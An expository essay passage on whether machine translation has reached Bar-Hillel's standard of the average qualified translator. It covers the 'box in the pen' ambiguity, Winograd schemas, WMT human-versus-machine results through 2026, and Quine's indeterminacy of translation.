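A language model also translates by predicting the next word, which it learns to do from text in many languages, some of it translated. After *La boîte était dans*, the choice of article determines how the model translates *pen*, because *parc* (playpen) takes *le* and *plume* (writing pen) takes *la*. If the network turns the 1.24 from the example into scores of 1.24 for *le* and −1.24 for *la*, softmax gives *le* a probability of 92%. In the sentence about ink, *le* gets 0.4%.

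The inkstand is harder because its association with writing favors one meaning and its size favors the other. The training, not the formula, determines which has more influence, so the only way to find out is to try it.

### Trials of the "pen" sentences

The first trials took place in May 1959 at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, the group whose thesaurus method Bar-Hillel had attacked with his inkstand example. In *Establishing the Contextual Meaning of Words*, Wordley (1959) tested the pair with punched cards. The card for "pen" had eight headings from Roget's Thesaurus, among them Writing, Inclosure and Prison. Comparing the cards for all the words in a sentence did not rule out either meaning of "pen".

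Wordley then compared only words that belong together grammatically. In "The inkstand is in the pen", this pairs "pen" with "in". Their cards share the headings Inclosure, Restraint and Prison, so the method correctly chose the meaning "enclosure". In "The pen is in the inkstand", the method had nothing to pair with "pen" and left all its meanings open. Wordley expected the surrounding text to supply the theme of writing.

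A method that used a pack of cards with no information about size correctly interpreted the sentence that Bar-Hillel had said a thesaurus would get wrong. But the method would choose the "enclosure" meaning of "pen" whenever the word came after "in", even in a sentence about ink in a writing pen.

Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read "The box was in the pen" and "The inkstand was in the pen" to four British and four American listeners, who could make no sense of either. One said that an inkstand "can't possibly be in a pen". After hearing Bar-Hillel's full story about Little John, all eight said "play-pen", although one objected that a boy old enough for a toy box was too old for a playpen. Bar-Hillel had claimed that readers understand the sentence in its context, and this small test by his opponents supports him. But people now usually quote the sentence without the story,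 which makes it harder to understand than his original example.

In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) argued that the test sentences were reversals of commonplace ones, such as "The pen is in the inkstand", and that nobody would naturally say them. She wanted counterexamples from real texts, with at least a page of context. To show how context helps, she wrote a mock lecture by a child psychiatrist in which a toddler fills his playpen with household objects, including the inkstand. A machine could detect how often "in the pen" recurred and translate it the same way each time. This might work for her lecture, which mentions the "play-pen" early on, but Bar-Hillel's story has no such clue.

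In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) had three systems translate the whole story into Italian. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, chose *penna*, the writing tool. Google Translate and DeepL, two translation services, chose *recinto*, an enclosure of the kind used for sheep. Farrell did not believe that either service had a sense of size. He also thought the story was ambiguous for people, since John might live on a farm, a possibility that came up in the discussion with Ellis's listeners 65 years earlier. One output from each system is very little evidence, but it shows that a capable language model could still fail on the most famous example in the field.

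For *Language models imply world models*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, the blogger asked Anthropic's Claude what "pen" meant in "the box was in the pen". Claude answered that it was probably a playpen or animal pen, "since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen". The blogger didn't ask for a translation, and noted that Bar-Hillel's example was presumably in Claude's training data. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen told Science News, for *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on. Claude's mention of size also doesn't prove that size determined its answer.

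The blogger's next example is better evidence because it is less famous. For "what suit was the king", Claude chose playing cards. For "what color is the king", it chose a chess piece, but it returned to cards when told that the sentence came from German. To do so, it used a fact that was not in the sentence, that German *Farbe* means both "colour" and "suit". In the same conversation, it accepted "what soot was the king" as a plausible question, though the blogger thought the grammar ruled it out.

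### Test sets built from pairs

A program that always gives "pen" the same meaning gets exactly one of the inkstand sentences wrong. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this principle to test translation from Chinese to English. Linguists wrote two sentences for each of 200 ambiguous Chinese words, one for each meaning. One word, for example, means an attack in a sentence about troops and research in a sentence about a technical problem. Translators supplied a right and a wrong English version of every sentence, and a system passed if it gave the right one a higher score. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

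He and his colleagues tested two generations of neural translation system, a recurrent network of a type introduced around 2015 and a Transformer. They trained both on nine million sentence pairs. They also tested language models by giving them only the two English versions and having them pick the more plausible one.

| System | What it saw | Right on ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Chinese and English | 54.3% |
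| Transformer | Chinese and English | 56.5% |
| GPT | English only | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 (smaller version) | English only | 80.3% |
| BERT (larger version) | English only | 81.8% |

The translation systems did badly, and the results for pairs are worse than the table suggests. In 74% of the pairs, the Transformer chose the same meaning for both sentences, so it got one right and one wrong. Given its overall score, it must have got both right in only about 20% of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. It seems to have mostly used the same meaning for each word, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

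The language models did much better, although they never saw the Chinese. The comparison isn't exact, because He and colleagues left out 76 of the test's 1,200 items whose answers couldn't be settled from the English alone. The test also covers ambiguous grammar as well as ambiguous words. Still, the result suggests that ordinary English text contains the knowledge needed to tell a sensible sentence from a silly one, and that the Transformer had not learned much of it from nine million translated sentences. Adding training data was still improving the Transformer's accuracy when the data ran out. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation systems do better on such problems when they start from a network already trained on large amounts of text.

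This did not end the mistakes. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has collected easy-looking sentences that translation systems get wrong. He began with Google Translate in 2016, moved on to DeepL, and by March 2023 was testing ChatGPT. Davis (2023), in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, warns against treating the collection as a benchmark, since he picked sentences that caused trouble. The collection is evidence that simple errors persisted through several generations of systems, but it does not measure how common they were.

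More recent tests suggest that a model's size matters, and that some "errors" are disputable. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) reports clear differences between larger and smaller models in experiments with ambiguous English words. But some of the mistakes came from the answer key, because dictionaries disagree about where one meaning ends and another begins, or separate meanings more finely than most readers would.

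### Winograd schemas

Pronouns cause a similar problem. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. A translator into French has to work out which is meant, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so "it" becomes *il* in the first sentence and *elle* in the second. As with the toy box, the obvious way to decide is to use knowledge of how containers and their contents compare in size. Wino-X, a set of translation problems in the *CRoW* (2023) benchmark, requires the same kind of choice about "it".

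Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In the example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs to test machine intelligence. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom took part in this history, recount it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

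Levesque's rules were meant to leave common sense as the only way to the answer. They excluded sentences in which only one answer made sense, such as one asking whether women or pills were "pregnant", and pairs in which one word is closely associated with another, as "fast" is with "racecar". Because the two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, a crude method such as always choosing the nearest noun gets half of them right. People score around 95%.

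For several years the test looked very hard. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on knowledge that people had entered for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a system first beat chance on the original collection in 2018, with 57.1%. In May 2019 Kocijan's group reached 72.5% on 273 of the sentences, and in November another group reached 90.1%. Both groups took a language model that had learned from large amounts of text and trained it further on problems of this type.

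The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the test without advancing language understanding. Once scores rose, critics looked for shortcuts, and one group found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and someone must get "it" repaired or removed. Association helps here because people often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.

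These 37 sentences alone can't explain the result. A system that got them all right and guessed the rest would average about 57%. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers, so at least 209 of the other 236 were correct.

The models may have used subtler shortcuts, though. A team led by Yanai Elazar argued in 2021 that lax scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences and leakage from the training text had inflated the results. When the team corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. Leakage is a serious possibility, since the schemas had been on the web for years. Unpublished schemas would be a fairer test, and Davis had written 60 in 2015 that were still unpublished in 2022.

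Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas is not a substitute for general common sense. This seems right, but translation requires less. In one of their examples, Joe has sold his house, bought another and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. A program can work out which house "it" means by noticing that "moving out of his old house" is a far more common phrase than "moving out of his new house". The first phrase is common because people do move out of their old houses, so its frequency reflects a fact about the world, though critics count using it as a shortcut. For translation, it matters more whether the program also gets new sentences right, and Elazar's corrections suggest that the models of 2019 did so less often than their scores implied.

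### Knowledge from training and knowledge from context

During training, a neural network for translation learns from other people's texts and stores what it learns in its weights. When it translates, the text on the page supplies the context of the particular situation. Weaver and Bar-Hillel argued only about the text on the page. The story of the toy box doesn't give the sizes of pens, but a machine may have learned them from other stories.

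Some translations depend almost wholly on what a model learned in training. Farrell's example is an Italian sentence meaning "*Brian di Nazareth* is a 1979 film", in which the title should become *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. Nothing in the sentence reveals this, and GPT-4 got it wrong each time he tried. Farrell attributes such failures to machines having access only to the surrounding words, and suggests that if Bar-Hillel was right about inference, no language model will ever be large enough to avoid them. But the English title appears in print in many places, so GPT-4's failure in 2024 is weak evidence that no model could learn it.

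Other translations depend on context that no amount of training can replace. To translate "my brother called" into Mandarin, a system needs to know whether the brother is older or younger, and it can't learn that from other people's books. The toy-box story needs both training and context. Training supplies the likely sizes of toy boxes and pens, and if an earlier sentence says that John lives on a farm, the same network with the same numbers should lean towards a sheep pen.

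Bar-Hillel's premise that readers, and therefore machines, need knowledge of the world to settle ambiguous words has held up fairly well. Systems that had learned from more text did better, and nobody has shown a system that handles new pairs reliably without such knowledge. This evidence doesn't prove the premise, because nobody can cleanly remove a network's knowledge of sizes and leave its vocabulary intact.

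Bar-Hillel was also right that the words around "pen" are not enough by themselves to settle its meaning. The Transformer that He and colleagues tested could use every word of the Chinese sentence, but it usually failed to switch meanings when the sentence required it. Most of the knowledge it lacked was in other texts. If the premise means that no text can supply that knowledge, the results for language models are strong evidence against it.

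People did not have to write the knowledge down for the machine fact by fact, as had been assumed. GPT-2 picked the sensible translation about 80% of the time without anyone having compiled facts for it. People wrote all the text it learned from, and the training text of later models includes whole encyclopedias. But they wrote that text for other people, and most of it is not about the sizes of pens.

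## How good automatic translation is now, by Bar-Hillel's own standard

Choosing the right meaning of "pen" is only one part of translating. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, so testing machines against it requires human and machine translations of the same texts, and competent judges who don't know which is which.

Researchers have made many such comparisons, and the results have changed a great deal since 2018 because both the machines and the tests have improved.

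### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. They meant that there was no statistically significant difference between the scores given to its translations and those given to human translations. Bilingual crowd workers gave the scores, judging sentences from a WMT test set one at a time.

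A result like this can mean that the translations are equally good, or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a difference. Critics soon gave three reasons to think the test was not sensitive enough.

One problem was that the judges saw each sentence alone. Most systems of the time also translated each sentence separately, so a machine could give a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, and judges reading single sentences would not notice. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. The professionals clearly preferred the human versions for accuracy when they saw whole articles, but not when they saw single sentences.

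The judges' lack of training also affected the results. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

The third problem was that about half of the Chinese text was itself a translation from English, made for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than other writing and to follow the wording of the original, so turning it back into English is easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. Toral's group found that the human translators did better than the machine on the articles first written in Chinese.

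Microsoft's system therefore did not meet Bar-Hillel's standard, although it probably came closer than any earlier one. WMT has since changed its methods to address all three problems. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language. The judges, many of whom were professional translators or linguists, saw each passage as part of its document. For most language pairs, they marked every error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Marking errors first makes it harder to give a translation a high score merely because it reads smoothly.

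### When the human translation stopped coming first

WMT's judges score the human reference translation the same way they score the competing translations. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined the campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators classified each error and a formula turned the errors into a score. Some of those campaigns included two human references.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Passages of it with a marked error |
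|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
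| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Most of the pairs changed from year to year, so part of the drop could come from the choice of languages. But English to German appears in all three years, and the best human translation for that pair fell from first place to sixth.

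The share of passages with errors is less informative than it looks. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had a marked error in 86% of its passages and ranked first, while the Spanish reference of 2024 had errors in 19% and ranked eighth. Some annotators are stricter than others, and three of them checked the English–Chinese translations, so each passage had more chances to be marked. Many of the marks concern style, but some of the errors are serious. Every reference contained material not in the original, and in one campaign about 15% of the errors were in names.

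The size of the machines' lead also depends on the scoring method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests a finer method on a sample of translations from WMT24. The original WMT scores could not separate seven of the eight entries, while the finer method sorted the eight into seven groups. The machines beat the human reference on accuracy, but different methods ranked the systems in different orders.

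### What a flawed reference does to the comparison

Suppose that average qualified translators would score 88 on a set of texts, but the one the organisers hired was in a hurry and scored 82. If the best machine scored 85, it would beat the hired translator without reaching Bar-Hillel's standard. If the organisers had instead hired an unusually good translator who scored 93, a machine that scored 90 would lose the contest and still meet the standard.

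A reference translation comes from one translator or one agency, so it gives only a rough idea of average human quality. At WMT25 a different sponsor paid for the translations in each language pair, and several agencies did the work, so some of the differences between languages are probably due to the agencies.

Tom Kocmi, who organises the WMT task, told the trade publication Slator that the translators were tired and short of time, and that they weren't allowed to start from machine output. He considers claims of human parity unreliable. These working conditions are a good reason to doubt that machines have overtaken translators at their best. They are a weaker objection here, because Bar-Hillel's standard was the average translator, who also works to deadlines. A reference that an agency produced under ordinary commercial pressure may be fairly close to what he had in mind, though one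 that is worse than ordinary commercial work can't be used to test his claim.

Bad references also do indirect damage, because many automatic scoring programs compare a machine's output with the reference. A correct translation can lose points for disagreeing with a mistake. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by planting errors in references. When they replaced names with other names, such as a little-known painter's with Picasso's, up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems changed order. Scores from human judges are therefore better evidence about Bar-Hillel's claim than scores from programs.

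### The results of 2025

The organisers of WMT25 deliberately made their test harder by using a program to estimate how hard each news article, social media thread and video transcript would be for a machine to translate, and keeping the most difficult ones. This should favour the human translators, which makes the machines' wins more impressive. The human reference finished in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Entries are in the same group if the scores can't reliably separate them.

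Two groups of machines finished ahead of the human reference in both English-to-Czech and English-to-Russian translation, and three groups did in English-to-Serbian. The reference was in the second group for English to Chinese, English to Ukrainian, Czech to German and Czech to Ukrainian.

The human reference translation did better in the other six language pairs, reaching the top group from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and from Japanese into Chinese. It was alone in that group from English into Icelandic and Japanese. In Icelandic, it scored 20 points out of 100 higher than the best machine translation, which came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

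The individual results are less certain than the general pattern. One person scored all the English–Czech translations. Thirty-nine judges scored the English-to-Chinese translations, but they agreed only slightly on the passages that all of them scored (a correlation of 0.23), so a small difference there between a human translator and a machine means little.

### The results of 2026

For its next conference, in October, WMT (2026) switched to having judges compare several translations of the same passage at once. It also gave its translators new instructions, encouraged them to post-edit machine output, and used no human reference translation for many language pairs.

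People did better this time. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores for 16 language pairs from the judgments that the organisers released. Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Human post-editing came eighth, behind six competing systems, if every passage counts equally, and second if every document does.

These rankings are only a rough guide. Human translations were available in just six of the 16 pairs, and the judges scored different entries on partly different texts. Comparing two entries on passages where both have scores is fairer. Kanojia's group entered translations that a program picked from the output of seven models. On 1,363 shared passages, this entry averaged 5.7 points less than human translation from scratch (78.0 against 83.7). On other shared passages, the same entry was 5.9 points behind the average of six leading systems.

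The two gaps are almost the same size, which suggests that the leading systems and the translators were about equally good. This is only suggestive because the two comparisons cover different passages and mostly different languages.

The type of material also affected the result. Judges scored translations of speech against the original video, while many systems worked from an automatic transcript that contained mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or a screenshot. Translators working from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8). Bar-Hillel was writing about printed articles, so the text-only results, where the machines did best, are closer to his question.

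Automatic scoring of the same translations gave nearly the opposite result. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model ranked human post-editing first, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. The model may score translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output usually does. Until someone settles this, a language model's scores are poor evidence on whether machines translate as well as people.

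### Sentences chosen because machines fail on them

Bar-Hillel tried to find single sentences that machines could not translate, and researchers have recently done the same on a large scale. For the *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) invited people to submit inputs that leading systems mistranslate. They accepted 3,456 inputs in 109 languages between May and September 2026.

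Each contributor writes an input, a correct translation, and one or more rules that describe the mistake to look for. Up to ten systems then translate the input, and a language model checks every translation against every rule. The platform accepts the example only if the contributor's translation passes and all but two of the systems break a rule. A second person who knows both languages checks that an expert could have translated the input correctly and that the mistake matters.

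One example for translation into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, refers to a woman, and the rule forbids it. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, which means health workers and can refer to men.

Like "The box was in the pen," this sentence contains a word with two possible translations, and a fact about the world rules one of them out. Only men can hold the men's record, so the nurses are men. The Czech example is closest to the inkstand example, because the word's most common translation is the wrong one. Like Bar-Hillel's German example *Schwester*, *sestra* can also mean "sister", so Google's version could be read as a sentence about two new sisters.

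The models' training data almost certainly included the fact that men hold men's records, but the models didn't use it. In 1960, Bar-Hillel raised this problem of drawing the right inference at the right moment. Zouhar and colleagues tested something close to it by showing the models the rules before they translated, which raised the average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%. They could usually avoid a mistake they had been warned about, but seldom predicted one themselves. However, some rules give away the answer, such as one that requires "babka" to mean a pastry, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the models already had the knowledge.

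The table below gives results for 911 text examples that Zouhar and colleagues selected mainly for their difficulty. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, judged the translations in both columns. For the first column it checked each translation against the rules, and for the second it gave each one a general score out of 100 without using the rules.

| Translator | Passed every rule | General score |
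|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 84.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 77.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 |

When Gemma 4 judged without the rules, it scored most of these models above the human translators. A judge that misses that the nurses are men will also miss the mistake. The table does not include the newer models that several companies have released since.

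### Why these pass rates don't measure average quality

Suppose one system mistranslates one sentence in 50 and another mistranslates one in 5,000. If someone searches until each system fails and keeps only the failures, both will have a pass rate of zero, although the second is a hundred times more reliable. The human score is just as artificial, since an example is included only if its author's own translation passes. If someone instead collected sentences that professional translators got wrong and machines got right, people would do terribly on them, but that wouldn't be evidence that the average translator is bad.

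Zouhar and colleagues say they did not design their collection of examples to estimate the quality that a typical user gets. But it does show that leading systems still fail on some short, clear sentences. The problem isn't limited to a few models, since 19 of the 29 models tested had played no part in choosing the examples and also did badly.

Even on this material, the failures were not always obvious to people. Twenty-two bilingual judges scored translations of 317 examples. Before they saw the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0, a small gap for texts that people had picked to make machines look bad. After they saw the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. Either the judges had missed many of the mistakes at first, or they had thought them less important than the contributors did.

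### Languages with little written text

Neural systems learn from text, so they should do worst in languages that have little of it. The most extreme result at WMT25 was for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. No entry averaged more than about 11 points out of 100. The four judges hardly agreed with one another, so the score is imprecise, but translations rated this low are far worse than anything a qualified translator could sell.

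Translation quality depends on more than the amount of text available in a language. WMT25 also tested Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with few written resources, and the best entry averaged 94.5. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, and a neural network can apply what it has learned from one language to a similar one. Maasai has no close relative with a large written literature.

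Machine translation into a smaller language can also come out in a larger neighbouring one. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate the same documents and used scoring programs to choose the best version of each. For 63 of 198 documents that should have been in Belarusian, the chosen version was in Ukrainian or Russian. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The programs had given high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Adding a language check removed these errors, and afterwards most of the Kazakh translations came from the two strongest models and scored close to the leading systems.

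The Armenian translations that Kanojia's group submitted, almost all of which came from those two models, scored higher still. They averaged 81 points, about the same as the best systems in the competition. There was no human translation into Armenian to compare them with, so we can't tell from the score whether they meet Bar-Hillel's standard. The same is true of Kazakh and Belarusian. For most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, nobody has made any comparison of this kind.

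### Novels, science and contracts

Literature got the highest scores at WMT25, although many people think of it as the hardest case for machines. In Chinese, Czech and Serbian, where machines beat the human reference, the top system averaged between 96 and 99 points on fiction. In Chinese, it scored more than ten points higher on fiction than on news.

The result is much less impressive than it sounds, and Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The organisers selected the news for difficulty but not the English fiction, which was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction site. The judges were also looking for errors, and a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice, which is much of what readers pay a literary translator for. The scores are decent evidence that machines can follow a plain story over many pages, but little evidence of how well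 they translate poetry or a carefully written novel.

Scientific writing is a more awkward gap, because the 1950s debate was mainly about it. WMT's organisers choose texts that annotators can judge without specialist knowledge, which rules out papers on brain surgery and physics. The closest thing in the 2025 test was a set of exercises for Czech schoolchildren, some in chemistry. Machines may well meet Bar-Hillel's standard on scientific articles, which are written plainly and full of terms that have only one translation, but WMT's scores don't establish that they do.

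An average score is the wrong measure for contracts, court papers and instructions for taking medicine. A translation with twenty clumsy phrases and one with a single missing "not" might get similar scores, but the missing "not" could kill a patient. Human translators make serious mistakes too. At WMT26, the translations people made from scratch contained about three major errors for every ten passages. Clients with important documents therefore often pay a second person to check the translation, and a machine as good as an average translator needs checking for the same reason.

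### Where machines meet the standard

For news, social media posts and other general writing, the best systems now translate from English into several widely written languages at least as well as an average qualified translator. The evidence is strongest for German. In 2024, two human translations into German competed, and five or more machines beat both. Machines also finished ahead of the human reference translations into Spanish in 2024, and into Chinese, Czech, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian in 2025. Human translators came first in 2026, which is a reason not to claim more. With better instructions and judges who saw the whole source, good translators were level with the best machines or slightly ahead.

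By 2025, machines had at best matched human translators in Korean, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic, and they were still behind in Japanese and Icelandic. Recent tests cover very little translation into English, which was what the American government wanted in the 1950s. Machines probably also meet the standard when translating into English from languages such as German and Russian, since most models have learned from more English than any other language.

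This is enough to refute the strongest version of Bar-Hillel's claim, that fully automatic translation of this quality was out of reach altogether, because one language pair is enough to disprove it. His 1962 forecast that unaided machines would never even approach qualified translators has failed by a wider margin. But it would be wrong to say that machines now meet his standard in general, because for most languages and many kinds of text they either fall short or have not been properly tested.

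The results also show that a machine can match a human translator without getting sentences like the one about the toy box right. In 2025, two groups of machines ranked above the human reference from English into Czech, though only one person judged them. A year later, three leading systems translated two male nurses as women in the same language pair. Human translators rarely make that mistake, but they make enough others that a machine can make it and still be better on average.

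## Impossibility claims about translation that held

Bar-Hillel's strongest claim failed, but several other negative claims about machine translation have held. Two of them come from Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which was mostly optimistic.

### Word-for-word translation

In 1949 newspapers reported that a computer in California would be used as a translator, and Max Zeldner wrote to the *Herald Tribune* to mock the idea. He translated the 23rd Psalm, which has 55 words in Hebrew, as well as he thought anyone could expect a machine to. His version began "Lord my shepherd no I will lack". Near the end, goodness and kindness "will chase me all days of my life", where English Bibles usually have "follow".

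Weaver agreed that this was useless as literature, but he blamed a procedure that does "little more than handle a one-to-one correspondence of words", whereas Zeldner had said that a machine could do no better. Zeldner's claim is now false, since language models can put the psalm into good English, though the psalm is hardly a fair test because they have almost certainly learned from published translations of it. Weaver's narrower claim about word-for-word translation is still true.

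The claim will stay true because a strict word-for-word program pairs each word with only one translation. It translates "pen" the same way every time, so it must get one of Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences wrong. A faster computer or a larger vocabulary makes no difference. The programmer can add phrases or rules based on nearby words, but then the program no longer translates word for word.

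The claim concerns good translation, but poor translation can still be useful. Weaver thought word-by-word translation might handle large volumes of technical writing, because a word in a mathematical article has very nearly one meaning. Bar-Hillel reported in 1960 that word-by-word output from Russian let an English reader who knew the subject get at least the gist, with considerable effort. Reifler's group in Seattle was then preparing a dictionary of about 200,000 entries for such a system. Bar-Hillel called the method "theoretically a triviality", though he granted that getting the most out of it took ingenuity.

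### Perfect translation

Weaver also thought that perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, but that a process with a stated error rate was almost surely attainable. As an example, he asked whether a machine that looked at five words on each side of an ambiguous word in a sociology text would have a 0.95 probability of choosing the right meaning 98% of the time. He guessed not, but he saw that people could make and check claims of this form.

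If a system gets a share p of its sentences wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen sentences contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.05. A system that gets all 300 right therefore has an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, on texts like those in the sample. Only testing every possible text could establish an error rate of zero, for a machine or a person.

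That makes perfection impossible to verify. Weaver gave no argument for the stronger claim that perfection is impossible to reach, but there is a decent one. A translator tries to preserve several things at once. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) lists some of them, including phrase structure, emotional connotation and ease of pronunciation. A translator can rarely keep them all in a pun or a rhyme. Sometimes the target language also requires a fact that the original leaves out, such as whether a brother is older or younger.

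None of this is specific to computers. WMT's annotators also marked many errors in the human translations. Bar-Hillel recognized that human translation is imperfect too, and said that his standard was not "some heavenly ideal of perfection". So Weaver's claim has held, but it gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people.

An error rate can be meaningful even when nobody can measure it. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) considers how a program might translate the communication of whales with no translated examples to learn from. It imagines a "mermaid" fluent in both English and the whales' language, who could mark the program's mistakes. This assumes that someone who knows both languages can tell which translations are right, but one of the best-known arguments in twentieth-century philosophy is that there is often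 no fact about which translation is right.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, published the same year as Bar-Hillel's survey, the American philosopher Quine (1960) imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" on many occasions and notes whether people agree. The linguist therefore needs to know which of two common replies means "yes". One way to find out is to repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which reply they give.

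If people agree with "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise, the whole sentence matches "There's a rabbit". The word *gavagai* could still apply to rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Pointing does not settle which, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of it.

To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, the linguist must first translate the local expression for "is the same as", and can adjust that translation to fit whichever meaning they chose for *gavagai*.

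| The linguist points to | "This gavagai X that gavagai?" | If *gavagai* is "rabbit" and X is "is the same as" | If *gavagai* is "rabbit stage" and X is "belongs to the same animal as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rabbit, twice | Yes | True | True |
| Two rabbits | No | False | False |

Both translations fit both answers. Quine held that similar adjustments elsewhere would keep the two in step with everything the speakers might ever say.

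Quine also made a larger claim, about whole sentences. He argued that different translation manuals could be "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another", and could translate the same sentence in ways that are not even loose paraphrases of each other. In his view, no hidden fact makes one manual right. He had no example, and explained that producing one would mean working out a second translation of an entire language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought he had a "trivial proof" of the claim about words like *gavagai*, but in some late works he called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture".

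Quine's thesis, if right, implies little about machines, because a human translator has the same evidence and the same freedom to choose. Quine said that even two people fluent in both languages could match up sentences in incompatible ways while speaking each language identically. His thesis therefore limits what "correct" can mean, since a translation is correct according to some translation manual. A machine that learns from human translations picks up the customary manual, which human judges also use, so Bar-Hillel's comparison between a machine and an average translator comes out the same whether or not Quine was right. Quine accepted that translation succeeds. He judged it by whether conversation goes smoothly, and thought there might be more than one way to achieve that.

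Many philosophers reject the thesis. One common objection is that evidence never completely settles a theory in physics either, an argument McGinn associates with Noam Chomsky in *Determinacy of Translation*. For example, some atoms might have their positive and negative charges swapped in a way that no observation reveals. Nobody takes this possibility seriously or concludes that there is no fact about the charge of an electron. Other people have senses and needs like ours, so we can reasonably assume that they too have a word for rabbits.

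Quine had considered the comparison with physics and thought it misleading, because physicists always work within some theory and judge truth from inside it. But we wonder what a foreigner's remark means without having any particular translation manual in mind, and two manuals that fit all the behaviour could give opposite answers. This explains why rival manuals would be a special problem if they existed, but it is not evidence that they do, and nobody has produced a pair for whole sentences.

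Dolan (1967) raised a different objection in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, published in a machine translation journal. Quine's tests for a translation manual rely on what speakers agree and disagree with. Dolan argued that people learning a language are probably guided by other evidence too. If so, that other evidence might settle a translation that Quine's evidence leaves open.

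In practice, people still settle on "rabbit". *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that a learner can learn words despite an unlimited number of candidate meanings by ranking them by plausibility, and calculates how weak the ranking can be and still work. The proposal for translating whales similarly relies on a language model's estimate of which English translations are plausible. Bostrom suspects that translation is indeterminate only to some degree, and probably not a high one.

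### Smooth output with hidden mistakes

The practical advice in Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey has aged better than his demonstration. He warned, for example, against smooth text that was only "95%" reliable, which he called low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". The figure was a slogan of the time, and he did not mean it literally.

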